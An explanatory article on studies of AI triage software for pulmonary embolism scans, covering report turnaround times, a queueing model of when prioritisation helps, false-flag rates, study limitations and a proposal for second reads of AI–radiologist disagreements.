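*Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) studied software that prioritises scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. It compared the time from scan to first report for patients who had a clot, before and after an American teaching hospital installed the software.

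| | Before AI | With AI | Mean saving (95% confidence interval) | Saving predicted by queue model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, 8 am to 5 pm | 68.9 minutes | 46.7 minutes | 22.2 minutes (5.9 to 38.6) | 29.6 minutes |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 minutes | 42.0 minutes | 2.8 minutes (−11.1 to 16.7) | 2.1 minutes |

The queue model explains the difference. During working hours, a new examination of any kind arrived every 2.17 minutes, and a typical one took about six minutes to read. Three radiologists would have been busy about 95% of the time, so a queue built up and moving a scan to the front was valuable. At other times, examinations arrived every 3.19 minutes and three radiologists would have been busy about 64% of the time, so most scans had little or no wait to avoid. According to the model, adding a fourth radiologist during working hours would have cut the AI's benefit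 almost to zero. A hospital with long queues might therefore help its patients as much by hiring another radiologist as by using the AI, though at a higher cost.

False flags did little damage here because the software examined only a small part of the queue. With the manufacturer's reported sensitivity of 90.6% and specificity of 89.9%, roughly four in ten flags would have been false. But chest scans for suspected clots made up about 2% of the examinations these radiologists read, so only about one examination in 200 moved ahead in the queue. A hospital that ran similar software for bleeds, fractures and several other conditions would have more flagged scans waiting at the front of the queue.

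Thompson and colleagues also varied the threshold in their model. As the threshold falls, the time saved for patients with clots first rises, because the software flags more of them, then levels off, and eventually declines as falsely flagged cases fill the front of the queue.

The measured saving is less certain than its match with the model suggests. The researchers discarded almost a third of the scans because staff had entered scan times later than the report times. Other things may also have changed between the two periods. The study measured the time to a report but not whether patients were treated sooner or survived more often.

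Other hospitals have had mixed results, perhaps because their queues differ. Thompson and colleagues cite one study that found a significant saving of 12 minutes and another in which a saving of 7 minutes could have been due to chance. The largest effect they cite was for unexpected clots on scans ordered for other reasons, where software cut the median time to a report from 7,772 minutes, more than five days, to 148 minutes. Routine scans can wait for days, so flagging them can save far more time. However, another study of unexpected clots found no significant change.

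Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that radiologists rejected fewer AI alerts over time, but they found no overall gain in speed. The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis stayed at 3.6 hours after the software was introduced, and for patients with a clot it rose from 3.2 to 3.6 hours. This measure includes the wait for the scan, which the software cannot shorten. The number of scans also grew by 16%, and each radiologist's monthly total rose from 5.3 to 10.4. Delays might have grown without the AI, but the study had no comparison that could show this.

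### Reading only the disagreements again

A hospital that cannot have two radiologists read every emergency scan could still have a colleague read those on which the first radiologist and the AI disagree. In Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' data, radiologists rejected 16% of the AI's positive results and 3% of its negative ones. If the AI flags 15 of every 100 scans, they would disagree on about five, so the colleague would read a twentieth as many scans as in full double reading. The colleague could read them the next morning. That would be late for a patient with a large clot, but better than never finding it.

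No one in that study read the disputed scans a second time, so we don't know how many errors a second reading would catch, but follow-up scans offer a hint. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, and the patient had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed in 54% of cases that the later scan showed no clot. Some of the original diagnoses may have been false positives, which expose patients to blood-thinning drugs they do not need. In other patients, treatment may have dissolved a real clot. Fewer than 4% of all patients returned for another scan, and they were probably not typical. A prompt second reading of the original scans would avoid both problems, provided the second radiologist did not know which opinion came from the AI.
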